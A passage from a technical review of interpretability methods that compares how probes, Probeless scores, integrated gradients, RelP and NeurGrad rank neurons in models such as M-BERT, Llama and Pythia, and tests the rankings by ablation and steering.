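Holding the probe fixed gives a fairer comparison of the rankings. The linear probe did better with units chosen by the Gaussian ranking when it used few units, and with units chosen by its own ranking when it used more. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

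### Changing the units

In the second test, which does not use a probe, Antverg and Belinkov first set the top units to zero. This had surprisingly little effect. In most cases they could remove about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. The model could see the word it had to predict, so there was probably a lot of redundant information about that word.

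They then moved the units towards the other value of the attribute:

h_i → h_i + α_i(μ′_i − μ_i),

where μ_i is unit i's mean for the current value and μ′_i its mean for the new one. The factor α_i falls from 8 for the top-ranked unit towards 0 for the lowest. A change counts as a success if the model predicts the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 Probeless units succeeded for 37% of words, while setting the same 50 to zero never did.

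The table gives the success rate in M-BERT's last layer at the point where changing more units stopped helping, with the number of units changed in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

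Across the 24 combinations of attribute and layer tested in M-BERT, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 and the linear ranking in the other five. The results were closer in XLM-R, where Probeless came first in 11 combinations and the linear ranking in eight, with five ties. The Gaussian ranking, which had given the best small sets of neurons for a probe, never came first in either model.

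Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same. The conclusion is reasonable, but the second test favours Probeless because it moves each unit by a multiple of the difference in class means, the same difference Probeless uses to rank units. For an attribute with two values, no other choice of k units would move the representation as far. Setting units to zero does not have this bias, and it showed no clear difference between the rankings. A fairer version of the second test would scale the changes so that the representation moves the same distance under all three rankings.

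Probeless may still have a real advantage. Gradient times change grows with how far a unit's activation moves between the classes, and Probeless measures that distance. The Fisher score divides the distance by the unit's spread, so a unit whose activation barely changes between classes can score highly if its activation is consistent within each class.

### Duplicate neurons and joint probes

Fan and colleagues compared ranking methods in pairs, using the lists of 10 to 50 BERT units that each method chose. Probeless shared up to 66% of its units with a probe that combines L1 and L2 penalties, and 55% with one that uses only L1. A probe with only an L2 penalty shared at most 29% with any other method. Fan and colleagues take agreement as a sign that the chosen units are informative, but warn that several similar methods could agree with each other and make a better one look worse. All six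 methods use only activations and labels, so even perfect agreement would not show that the model uses those units.

If many neurons are near-duplicates, that could explain the low agreement with the L2 probe. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and a linear probe gives them weights β_1 and β_2. Only β_1 + β_2 affects the prediction, and the L1 penalty, |β_1| + |β_2|, is the same for every split of that sum in which both weights have the same sign. If one neuron's activations are 1% larger, the L1 penalty is lowest when that neuron gets all the weight, because a slightly smaller weight then produces the same prediction. The other neuron gets zero weight, though it may be the one that later layers use.

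For a fixed total weight, the L2 penalty, β_1² + β_2², is smallest when the weights are equal, so neurons in a large group of duplicates can rank low. If 100 identical neurons share a total weight of 1, each gets 0.01 and ranks below a single neuron with a weight of 0.05.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an L1 probe to find a small set of MLP neurons that distinguish a model's false answers from its correct ones. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Of the 22 neurons the probe selected, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it left out. When they used an L2 penalty instead and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained, and for one set of questions none did.

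Cavus and colleagues also set the nine neurons selected on TriviaQA to zero. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They report that zeroing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce this drop, so the selected neurons have some effect. But a drop in accuracy is evidence against the idea that these neurons cause errors, although the set could also include neurons that predict correct answers.

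### Predicting errors before the answer

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tested whether MLP neurons can predict a factual error before the model has written any of its answer. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt in Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their score for a neuron is

R_n = |mean of δ_n on wrong answers − mean of δ_n on correct answers| · ‖w_n‖,

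where δ_n is the neuron's activation minus the input to its nonlinearity. The score includes the length of the write vector but not its direction, so it does not measure whether the neuron pushes towards any particular answer. Like a raw projection, it also changes when one rescales a gated neuron, because the subtracted term does not scale with the activation. Two other versions of δ_n that they tried avoid this problem, and one of them predicted errors almost as well.

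The neurons were chosen using 8,000 examples from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. New probes were then trained on those neurons for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, a linear probe on only 16 selected neurons did better than one on the entire residual stream after the last layer.

Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared the selected neurons with random sets that had the same number of neurons from each layer. They drew 250 such sets at each of seven sizes, from 4 neurons to 256, and trained the same linear probe on each. Uniformly random sets would be a weak control for a small selection, because most of the selected neurons are in the middle and later layers, where errors are easier to predict, and they could give better predictions for that reason alone. With the layers matched, any remaining advantage must come from the choice of neurons within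 them.

On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for all three models at every size, and their advantage was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, selection helped Mistral with up to 64 neurons and helped Llama slightly with up to 128, but it did not help Qwen at any size. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so small differences there are uncertain.

With much larger sets of neurons, selection stopped helping even on the data used to choose them. When the sets had as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, the selected sets had AUROCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 in the three models, while uniformly random sets of the same size averaged 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768. This is probably because the top-ranked neurons carry much of the same information, whereas a random set covers more of the network.

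### Why random sets catch up

*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) had already found this kind of redundancy. In that study, 280 to 330 units, a small fraction of the network, were enough to tag parts of speech and word meanings. When units are this redundant, the choice of units matters less as the set grows, as a simple model shows.

Suppose that each neuron's activation is a_n = c·t + e_n, where t is a shared quantity, such as how obscure the question is, and e_n is independent noise. Let t and e_n each have a variance of 1 within each class, and let F_t be the Fisher score of t itself. The average of K such neurons then has a Fisher score of

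F_K = F_t √(Kc² / (1 + Kc²)).

Suppose F_t = 1.2, c² is 0.5 for selected neurons and 0.05 for random ones, and activations are normally distributed. Four selected neurons then have an AUROC of 0.756, and four random ones 0.635. With 256 neurons, the AUROC is 0.801 for selected neurons and 0.793 for random ones. Averaging removes the noise in both cases, and neither set can exceed 0.802, the AUROC of t.

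*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in four models answering medical questions. Selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets smaller than about 50, and the two were about equal by 300. The single direction along which activations vary most had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.77 to 0.86 for the best probes. Most of the signal could therefore come from one shared quantity.

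In some of these models, that quantity may be little more than the type of question. The study pools four sets of questions with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, gets 74% of the questions wrong in one set and 5% in another. Based on the published counts, a detector given only the set each question came from would have an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, close to the probes' 0.80 and 0.77. For Llama 3.1 8B, the detector would have 0.67 and the probe has 0.86, so that probe must use something more.

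A neuron can predict a label even when the model doesn't use that neuron to produce its answer. For example, a neuron that responds to the format of an exam question can predict errors because the model does badly on exams, but changing that neuron does not give the model the medical knowledge it lacks. When a label is spread over many neurons in this way, a high AUROC is common and is weak evidence of which neurons the model uses.

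Vankadaru and colleagues also steered the models by changing the selected neurons, but this did not work significantly better than the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a truth probe in Gemma 2. The null result in the medical models is weaker than it looks, because some comparisons included fewer than 50 wrong answers. Across all tests, selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 and random ones by 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so a small advantage for the selected neurons is still possible.

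Redundancy also makes a failed ablation hard to interpret. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction that a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. The model could be using the remaining information, so an ablation with no effect does not show that the model ignores the variable. When Jiang repeatedly removed directions that a linear probe could use, representations that had looked irrelevant turned out to account for most of the task performance. The 400 units that Antverg and Belinkov could set to zero may also matter to M-BERT when the other units do not hold the same information.

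### Detectors and shortlists

Decodability can still be used to build a detector, because a detector only has to read the model's state. A neuron that predicts errors is useful for this even if nothing downstream depends on it. Selecting neurons helps most when the detector has to be very small. Gao and colleagues compared their selected neurons with random sets of the same size in six models and on four sets of questions, and the selected neurons gave higher accuracy in 23 of the 24 comparisons. In Llama 3.1 8B, a detector using about nine selected neurons classified 70.1% of TriviaQA answers correctly, against 56.1% for a random set. A detector needs to be tested on each type of question separately, because it may have learned only to recognise the difficult type.

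Decodability can also narrow the search for neurons to intervene on. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. The neurons therefore affect compliance, although the probe selected them using factual errors.

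Looking at activations first is better justified for patching, because if a neuron has the same activation on both prompts, one can exclude it without a test. An AUROC near 0.5 is not enough to exclude a neuron, because its activation could rise in half of the prompt pairs and fall in the other half. A shortlist from an L1 probe should also include the neurons most strongly correlated with the chosen ones, since the model may be using a duplicate that the probe discarded.

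## Verb agreement and a two-step question in Llama 3.1: gradient scores tested by ablation

A gradient score depends on how the rest of the network uses a neuron's activation. Decodability ignores this, and projection accounts only for the direct path to the output. Gradient scores should therefore better predict the effect of removing a neuron. Arora and colleagues tested gradient-based rankings in Llama 3.1 8B by keeping the top few hundred MLP neurons and replacing every other MLP neuron's activation with its average.

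### Agreement pairs and two tests of a circuit

Each test item is the beginning of a sentence that needs a singular or a plural verb. It is paired with a version in which one noun changes number, so the verb must change too.

| Opening | Verb | Partner | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
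| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each of the four types, Arora and colleagues ranked neurons on 300 pairs and tested the ranking on 40 others. The output metric m is again the logit difference between the correct verb form and the incorrect one.

They call the selected neurons a circuit, C. A neuron at two token positions counts as two members. To measure what the circuit can do alone, they set every neuron outside it to its mean activation and record m(C). To measure what the model can do without it, they set only the circuit's neurons to their means and record m(not C). With m(all) for the intact model and m(none) for the model with every neuron set to its mean, the two test scores are

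faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)),

completeness = (m(not C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)),

where each m is an average over the test pairs. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4 and the fully ablated one 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 3.3, its faithfulness is 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the completeness is 0.2.

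Both scores are needed because neurons can be redundant. Suppose two neurons carry the same information and either is enough to produce the right verb. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but removing it does no damage because the other neuron still produces the right verb, so its completeness is also 1. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out neurons that push towards the wrong verb.

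### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, as in the five-neuron model, replace the slope at one activation value with the average slope between two. With a_n and a′_n for the neuron's activations on the original sentence and its partner, and Δ_n = a_n − a′_n, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record the activations.
2. Run the original sentence ten more times, with the activation set to a′_n + (i/10)Δ_n on run i, and compute ∂m/∂a_n each time.
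3. Average the ten gradients and multiply by Δ_n.

A positive score means that the neuron's value on the original sentence supports the correct verb, compared with its value on the partner.

Arora and colleagues write the formula for one neuron at a time, but their setup needs only ten backward passes. Ten passes can score hundreds of thousands of neurons only if many of them move along their paths together, which changes what the score measures. In the five-neuron model, moving neuron B alone gives it a score of 2.5, exactly the effect of resetting it. If all four first-layer neurons move together, the later neuron E never switches off, and B's score becomes 3. The joint scores still add up to the effect of resetting the whole group, but a neuron's score may not match the effect of resetting that neuron alone.

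The method was designed for a network's inputs, and researchers have adapted it to neurons in several ways. The version above, called IG-activations, changes the neurons' values directly. Another, IG-inputs, moves the input embeddings from one sentence to the other, averages each neuron's gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the neuron's activation. This can misstate the neuron's effect if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose a neuron stays at 0 until the last tenth of the path and then rises to 1, and its gradient is 0 until the last tenth and 5 during it. IG-inputs gives a score of 0.5. A third version, conductance, multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step and adds up the results. It gives 5, which is the amount m gains through the neuron. Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled version, but recent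 benchmarks don't use it.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It runs the model normally, then computes the gradient as if three quantities were constants:

- the divisor in each normalisation step
- the attention weights, which determine how much each head takes from each token
- the factor σ(z) in the gated MLP's nonlinearity, SiLU(z) = zσ(z), where σ is the logistic function.

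The score is this modified gradient multiplied by the change in activation. The ablations that test the ranking use the original model, so an error in the approximation can produce a bad ranking without making a bad circuit look good.

Freezing σ(z) makes sense for a reset to zero. At z = −2, SiLU is −0.238, so its average slope between zero and −2 is −0.238 divided by −2, or 0.119, which is also the frozen slope. RelP therefore gets the effect of a reset to zero exactly right at this one nonlinearity, as integrated gradients would with many steps. The true slope at −2 is −0.091, which would give the wrong sign.

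A gated MLP also multiplies two functions of its input, and RelP halves the gradient there. If the two factors are 3 and 4, their product is 12, and the gradient is 4 for the first factor and 3 for the second. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 12 twice, or 24 in total, which is twice the actual output. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 12. Without this half rule, a score would double every time a path went through a gated MLP.

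The half rule makes RelP divide up credit, so a neuron's score can differ from the effect of ablating it, even in this simple case. If one neuron supplies all of the factor 3, setting it to zero removes all 12 units, but its score is 6. A neuron that supplies both factors has the same ablation effect but a score of 12.

Freezing these quantities also makes the scores completely miss some effects. They omit a neuron's effect on which tokens a head attends to and, because normalisation is frozen, the effect of confidence neurons that act by lengthening the residual vector. Neither omission should matter much for verb agreement if attention patterns are similar in the two sentences and the logit difference depends mainly on number, but both could matter in other tasks.

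### Circuits of about 200 neurons

With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. These outputs are the coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, and earlier studies often used them as the baseline when comparing neurons with SAE features. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately but not on the output coordinates. Each neuron writes to all 4,096 coordinates, so a computation that uses only a few neurons is spread over thousands of coordinates.

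SAE features still had a small advantage over neurons under integrated gradients, but RelP removed it. With about 200 neurons, averaged over the four sentence types, faithfulness and completeness were both nearly perfect. Those 200 are fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's 458,752 neurons per token position. RelP also did better than integrated gradients for MLP outputs and for the residual stream, but not for SAE features of the residual stream.

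Pairs like these are easy to write for verb agreement but hard for most behaviours of interest, so Arora and colleagues repeated the ranking without the partner sentences. They used zero as the baseline, which makes the RelP score the activation times the modified gradient. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both results also held when the test replaced activations with zero instead of their means.

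In Gemma 2 2B, neuron circuits were also about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They came close to circuits of SAE features, whether the autoencoder had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. The pattern was the same in Gemma 2 9B with the smaller autoencoder.

### No comparison with projection or decodability

These experiments compare RelP with integrated gradients, and neurons with other units. They show that a gradient-based score can identify a small set of neurons that is enough to determine the verb. Because they don't rank neurons by projection or decodability, they don't show whether either of those scores would have found a worse set.

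The paper ranks the top neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" by integrated gradients, and the list suggests where a projection ranking would fail. Of its 100 entries, 82 are at the last token, 14 at the subject and four at the preposition. The 18 at earlier tokens have no direct path to the final logits, so a ranking by direct contribution would score them zero. One of them, neuron 4140 in layer 17, fires on plural nouns in several languages and has a score of 0.112 at the subject.

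Of the 82 entries at the last token, 19 are in layer 31, the final layer. Their gradient is the direct projection, apart from normalisation, so a ranking by direct contribution should find nearly all of them. The two highest scores in the list, 0.516 and 0.357, belong to neurons in layers 30 and 29, where only one or two later layers can change the result. It is less clear whether the ranking would find the other neurons at the last token, especially those in layers 18 to 28.

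Decodability would probably do better at the subject, because a neuron that responds to plural nouns separates the two sentences by definition. But many neurons there could respond to plurals even if no later layer uses their output. One could test this with little new work by ranking the neurons by direct contribution and by Fisher score on the same 300 pairs, then plotting faithfulness and completeness against circuit size for all three rankings.

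### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Verb agreement depends on one piece of information, whether the subject is singular or plural. Arora and colleagues also studied questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can reach the answer, "Austin", by first identifying the state as Texas. They wrote 50 such questions for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and traced each one separately.

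Arora and colleagues had no partner sentence, so they used RelP with a zero baseline. They kept each neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the metric, which was the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron can increase this sum by raising every logit equally, which doesn't affect the answer. That may be one reason some neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset. The researchers removed 12 of these neurons by hand because they were always active.

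For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. A language model had already written a short description of each neuron from examples of text that activates it. The researchers picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Texas" group has only two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21.

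They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. One would expect this if the group's two neurons encode which state the question is about and other neurons encode that the answer should be a capital.

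This is strong evidence that steering these groups can change the answer, but weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute. A factor of 0 is an ordinary ablation, but a factor of −4 gives a neuron a value it may never have on real text. Trying the whole range of factors also makes it easier to find one that changes the answer. Steering random groups of the same size over the same range would show how much easier.

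In a narrower test on all 50 questions, the researchers multiplied the activation of a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, by factors from 0 to 2. This neuron has the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Steering it could change the top answer from the capital to the state, from "Austin" to "Texas" for example, on a majority of the questions. The model therefore had the state available and needed this neuron to produce the capital.

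The "Texas" neurons show why a gradient and a projection can disagree about the middle step. Suppose a later MLP neuron computes the product of two quantities, t for "the state is Texas" and c for "the question asks for a capital", and writes towards "Austin". If both are 1, its activation is 1. Resetting t to zero removes the whole contribution, and the gradient with respect to t is c, which is also 1. The neuron that supplies t, like neuron B in the five-neuron model, only has to write something that the later neuron can read, which doesn't have to point towards "Austin".

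The model also needs the information that Dallas is in Texas when the question asks for the state's governor or largest city, and a direct push from the neuron towards "Austin" would then be an error. In those cases, c and the gradient of the "Austin" logit with respect to t are both 0. The gradient thus changes with the question, while the projection stays the same. If the neuron is at the "Dallas" token, it also has no direct path to the answer, whatever its write vector.

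A "Texas" neuron could still have a large projection onto "Texas", so a search for the middle step by projection should use the output direction of the intermediate answer. Unlike ranking by gradient, this requires knowing the intermediate answer in advance.

### Attribution scores as a probe

Arora and colleagues combine a gradient-based score with decodability in a further experiment on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They look for neurons that are important only when the answer has a particular last digit. For a digit such as 7, they compute each neuron's AUROC as usual, but from its RelP score on each problem instead of its activation.

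Computing AUROC on attribution scores removes neurons that carry the label but have no effect. Neuron C in the five-neuron model separates the classes perfectly by activation, but its gradient is always zero, so its attribution scores would have an AUROC of 0.5. In Llama, each of the ten digits had at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The best neurons for answers ending in 1 and 2 reached 0.999 and 0.998. As a check, the researchers looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers other than 10. For divisors that share no factor with 10, the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

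However, a high value does not prove that the neuron's activation encodes the digit. The metric is the sum of the highest logits, so the output direction changes with the answer. A neuron that fires equally on every sum and always promotes numbers ending in 7 would have a high attribution score only when such a number is among the top five candidates, which is mostly when the answer ends in 7. The AUROC would be close to 1 for its attribution scores but 0.5 for its activation. Reporting both would distinguish this neuron from one that has computed the digit.

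### Would sorting find such neurons anyway?

Ranking neurons by estimated effect will put influential ones at the top of the list in almost any network, including one with random weights. Suppose the effects of 458,752 neurons were drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 200 largest would add up to about 715, while the sum of all the effects would typically be about 677 above or below zero. So the fact that a few hundred top-ranked neurons can move the output a long way is not by itself evidence of a special mechanism.

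Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation excludes neurons that have a large gradient but the same activation on both prompts, as well as neurons that change a lot without affecting the output. This is a good reason to prefer the product to the raw gradient, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the product is itself an estimate of the effect, and sorting by it will still put the largest effects first.

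The agreement results are less likely to come from random effects. Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on new pairs, where effects that varied randomly between sentences would average out. Their circuits also include neurons with large negative scores. If the effects were random, about half of the neurons with the largest absolute scores would have negative scores, and the effects of the top 200 would mostly cancel. Only about an eighth of the 100 listed neurons have negative scores.

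In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) provide a further control by applying the same ranking at different points in a model's training. They studied Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, on sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors". They ranked neurons at the subject by RelP and counted how many were needed to pass two tests at 50%.

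The tests measure the model's preference for the correct verb, again as a logit difference. *Necessity* is the share of this preference that disappears when the neurons are set to their mean activations. *Sufficiency* is how far the preference moves towards its value on the partner sentence when the neurons are set to their activations from that sentence.

After 2,000 training steps, the model already chose the right verb in both sentences of 99% of pairs, but it took about 555 neurons to pass. The number fell to 21 at step 18,000 and rose to 41 at step 50,000. By the end of training, at step 143,000, it was about 31, although accuracy had fallen slightly to 95%. Training concentrated the behaviour in fewer neurons. Sorting alone cannot explain the drop, because the researchers sorted the neurons in the same way each time.

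### With and without the paths through later MLPs

Yao and colleagues modified RelP by blocking the gradient through every other MLP when they scored a neuron, so it could reach the neuron only through the residual stream and attention heads. They call the result the direct score, but it includes more than the neuron's direct effect on the logits, since a neuron at the subject can still receive credit for what attention carries to the last token. The score falls between direct projection and the full gradient.

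Arora and colleagues had used the same restriction to score connections between neurons. They started from 1,000 neurons with up to 500,000 possible connections per example, and keeping about 100,000 connections gave over 80% faithfulness. The restricted score did better than one that included paths through intermediate MLPs. The restriction is natural for scoring a connection, because an effect that passes through a third neuron belongs to two other connections, but it is harder to justify for a neuron's total importance. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their version underweights neurons that work through later MLPs. Including effects that pass through later MLPs, however, credits the same effect to both the earlier neuron and the later one.

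They therefore ranked the neurons of the fully trained model both ways. The top 50 lists shared 42 neurons, but the top 1,024 lists shared only 356. The longer lists would share at most about eight neurons by chance, so the rankings are clearly related, but nearly two thirds of the neurons in each longer list are missing from the other.

These disagreements had little effect on the intervention results. Yao and colleagues tested each list of 1,024 neurons together with the relevant attention heads. They also measured how much of the improvement over the heads alone came from the first 16 neurons.

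| Measure | Later MLPs blocked | Later MLPs included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity, 1,024 neurons | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Sufficiency, 1,024 neurons | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| Share of the gain in necessity from the top 16 | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| Share of the gain in sufficiency from the top 16 | 64.6% | 66.3% |

Two lists that differ in 668 of their 1,024 neurons thus had almost the same effect on the output. The top 16 neurons in each list account for more than half of the gain, so most of the others matter very little individually. Overlap far down the lists is therefore almost no help in judging which ranking is better.

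Yao and colleagues also built a much smaller circuit of one attention head and 18 neurons, ten at the subject and eight at the last token. Setting the circuit to its mean activations reduced the preference for the correct verb from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Patching in its activations from the partner sentence changed the preference to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. All 18 neurons were in the top 35 of both rankings. The researchers used the score with later MLPs blocked to find candidates, which partly explains why the neurons rank high on it. The result is better evidence for the full ranking, which they did not use.

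Integrated gradients also ranked all 18 neurons in the top 35, and its top 50 shared 44 neurons with RelP's. Changing the baseline, by multiplying the gradient by the activation itself instead of by its change between the two sentences, left the order of the top 50 unchanged. This result is less informative than it seems because the data contain equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, and the metric changes sign between them. If a neuron's gradient is g on plural sentences and −g on singular ones, with mean activations a_p and a_s, the activation version averages g(a_p − a_s)/2 and the change version averages g(a_p − a_s). The scores then differ by a factor of two for every neuron, so the ranking is the same.

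The ten neurons at the subject allow a rough comparison with decodability. They fire strongly on plural nouns and stay near zero on singular nouns and other words. Yao and colleagues also ranked the neurons in each layer by the Probeless score, the difference between a neuron's mean activations on plural and singular nouns. Six of the ten ranked first among the 8,192 neurons in their layer. A search by this score would therefore have found much of the circuit without a gradient.

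It would also have found neurons outside the circuit. The ten neurons come from layers 1 to 12, and in six of those layers the most plural-selective neuron is not among them. Some of these six neurons may still contribute a little, because the researchers wanted a small circuit and left out neurons when ablating them had hardly any effect.

At the last token, three of the eight neurons promote the correct verb form and five oppose it. Setting all five opposing neurons to their means increased the preference for the correct verb by 24.7%. All five fire on subjects of one grammatical number, so a decodability score could identify them as informative, but it could not show that they oppose the correct verb. Their write vectors do show this, because they point away from the correct verb and at most one layer comes after these neurons.

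Agreement in Pythia may be an easy case for the restricted gradient, because a single head carries most of the information from the subject to the last token. In the Dallas question, the "Texas" neurons may depend on later MLP neurons to look up the capital. Blocking the gradient through those later MLPs would remove that part of the "Texas" neurons' score, so they could drop out of the top 50 even though suppressing them changes the answer.

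## Factual recall: whether the gradient predicts the effect of changing a neuron

The verb agreement studies mostly ablated neurons in groups. A ranking can pass such a test even if its scores for individual neurons are wrong, as long as the important neurons are near the top. Studies of factual recall test the scores more directly. They changed one neuron at a time in small steps while a model answered a question, such as what someone's native language is, and compared the change in the model's answer with the change the gradient predicts.

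Gradient ranking for facts dates back to *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), which used integrated gradients to find neurons for fill-in-the-blank facts. It reported that suppressing or amplifying these neurons changed how strongly the model expressed the fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questioned whether such neurons store knowledge.

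### Moving one neuron at a time

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested nine models: three versions of BERT, Phi-3-mini, and five Llama 2 models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. For each model, they drew 1,000 factual prompts with one-token answers that the model got right. They shifted one neuron's activation at a time by amounts from −10 to 10, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. This takes 100 forward passes per neuron per prompt, so they could test only samples of neurons.

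They call a neuron linear if the shift and the change in probability have an absolute correlation of at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. In BERT-large, 88% of the tested neurons were linear, compared with 96% in the other two BERT models and 92% to 97% in the Llama 2 chat models. They tested 100 neurons per prompt on 1,000 prompts, or 200 prompts for the 70-billion-parameter model. According to the appendix, these were the neurons with the largest gradients. Random neurons also had a strong average correlation, even for shifts of up to 10, though it was stronger over smaller ranges.

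Single neurons have very little effect in the larger models. In *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, a 2024 technical report by the same three researchers, the absolute gradients of all neurons add up to 129.7 in BERT-base but only 0.36 in Llama 2 7B, which is one to two millionths per Llama neuron. Moving an average Llama neuron by 2 therefore changes the answer's probability by a few millionths. The final softmax is almost exactly linear over such a small change, so any curvature has to come from the layers between the neuron and the softmax.

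The gradient's predictions can also have large errors when the correlation is 0.95. Suppose that a shift of δ changes the output by δ + 0.3δ², in some small unit. Over evenly spaced shifts from −2 to 2, the correlation is 0.951, so the neuron counts as linear. Its gradient at zero shift is 1, which predicts a change of −2 for a shift of −2, but the real change is −0.8.

Comparing the gradient with the fitted slope would not reveal that the gradient overstates the effect of this reset by a factor of 2.5. Zhao and colleagues fit a line through the origin and call its slope the neuron empirical gradient. Because the shifts are symmetric, the squared term cancels in the fit, so the fitted slope is exactly 1, the same as the gradient.

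Predictions are less reliable when many neurons change at once. Zhao and colleagues shifted up to 4,096 randomly chosen neurons together, each in the direction that should raise the answer's probability. With shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation stayed at 0.7 or more in BERT-base and Llama 2 7B. With shifts of up to 2, it stayed above 0.8 in BERT-base. For 4,096 neurons in Llama 2 7B, they report only that it was above 0.5.

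### The sign that NeurGrad corrects

Zhao and colleagues then compared the measured slopes with the gradients from an ordinary backward pass, again using 100 neurons on each of 1,000 prompts. The absolute values agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.961. With signs included, the average was −0.43. They therefore propose an estimator called NeurGrad, which multiplies the gradient by the sign of the activation:

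NeurGrad_n = sign(a_n) · ∂p/∂a_n,

where p is the probability of the correct answer. The table gives each method's correlation with the measured slopes.

| Model | Gradient | Integrated gradients | NeurGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | −0.891 | 0.736 | 1.000 |
| BERT-large | −0.931 | 0.717 | 0.996 |
| BERT-wwm | −0.891 | 0.858 | 0.999 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.814 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.197 | 0.726 | 0.997 |
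| Llama 2 70B | 0.028 | Not run | 1.000 |

NeurGrad took 0.16 seconds in Llama 2 7B, compared with 19.3 seconds for integrated gradients.

The negative correlations are odd, because if a neuron's response is a straight line, the gradient is the slope of that line, including its sign. In *About the sign of gradients from token probability w.r.t. intermediate activations*, a PyTorch forum thread about a similar puzzle, K. Frank likewise says that the sign of an activation has no special role in a correctly computed gradient.

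One possible explanation is that a positive shift in the experiment moved activations away from zero, so that negative activations became more negative. The measured slope would then be sign(a_n) times the gradient, which is the formula for NeurGrad. The technical report gives an average activation of −0.04 and a typical minimum of −0.17 for BERT-base, so most of its activations are probably slightly negative. Most gradients would then have the opposite sign from the measured slope, and the correlation would be strongly negative. Llama's gated activations average zero, and if they are positive about as often as negative, the correlation would be close to zero, as it roughly is.

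This is only a guess, since the paper doesn't describe the shifts this way. One could check it by adding 0.1 to a single negative activation and seeing which way the probability moves. If the guess is right, the plain gradient is the correct one to use for predicting the effect of adding a number to an activation, and NeurGrad instead measures whether the neuron's current activation supports the answer. Multiplying NeurGrad by |a_n| gives a_n ∂p/∂a_n, the usual estimate of what the neuron's activation contributes compared with an activation of zero. Ranking neurons by absolute value gives the same order for NeurGrad and the plain gradient.

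In another test on Llama 2 7B, Zhao and colleagues chose the top 1, 4 or 16 neurons by each method and shifted them by up to 1. Shifting NeurGrad's neurons raised the answer's probability the most. But NeurGrad could also use neurons with negative slopes, by shifting them the other way, while integrated gradients and a third method used only neurons with positive scores.

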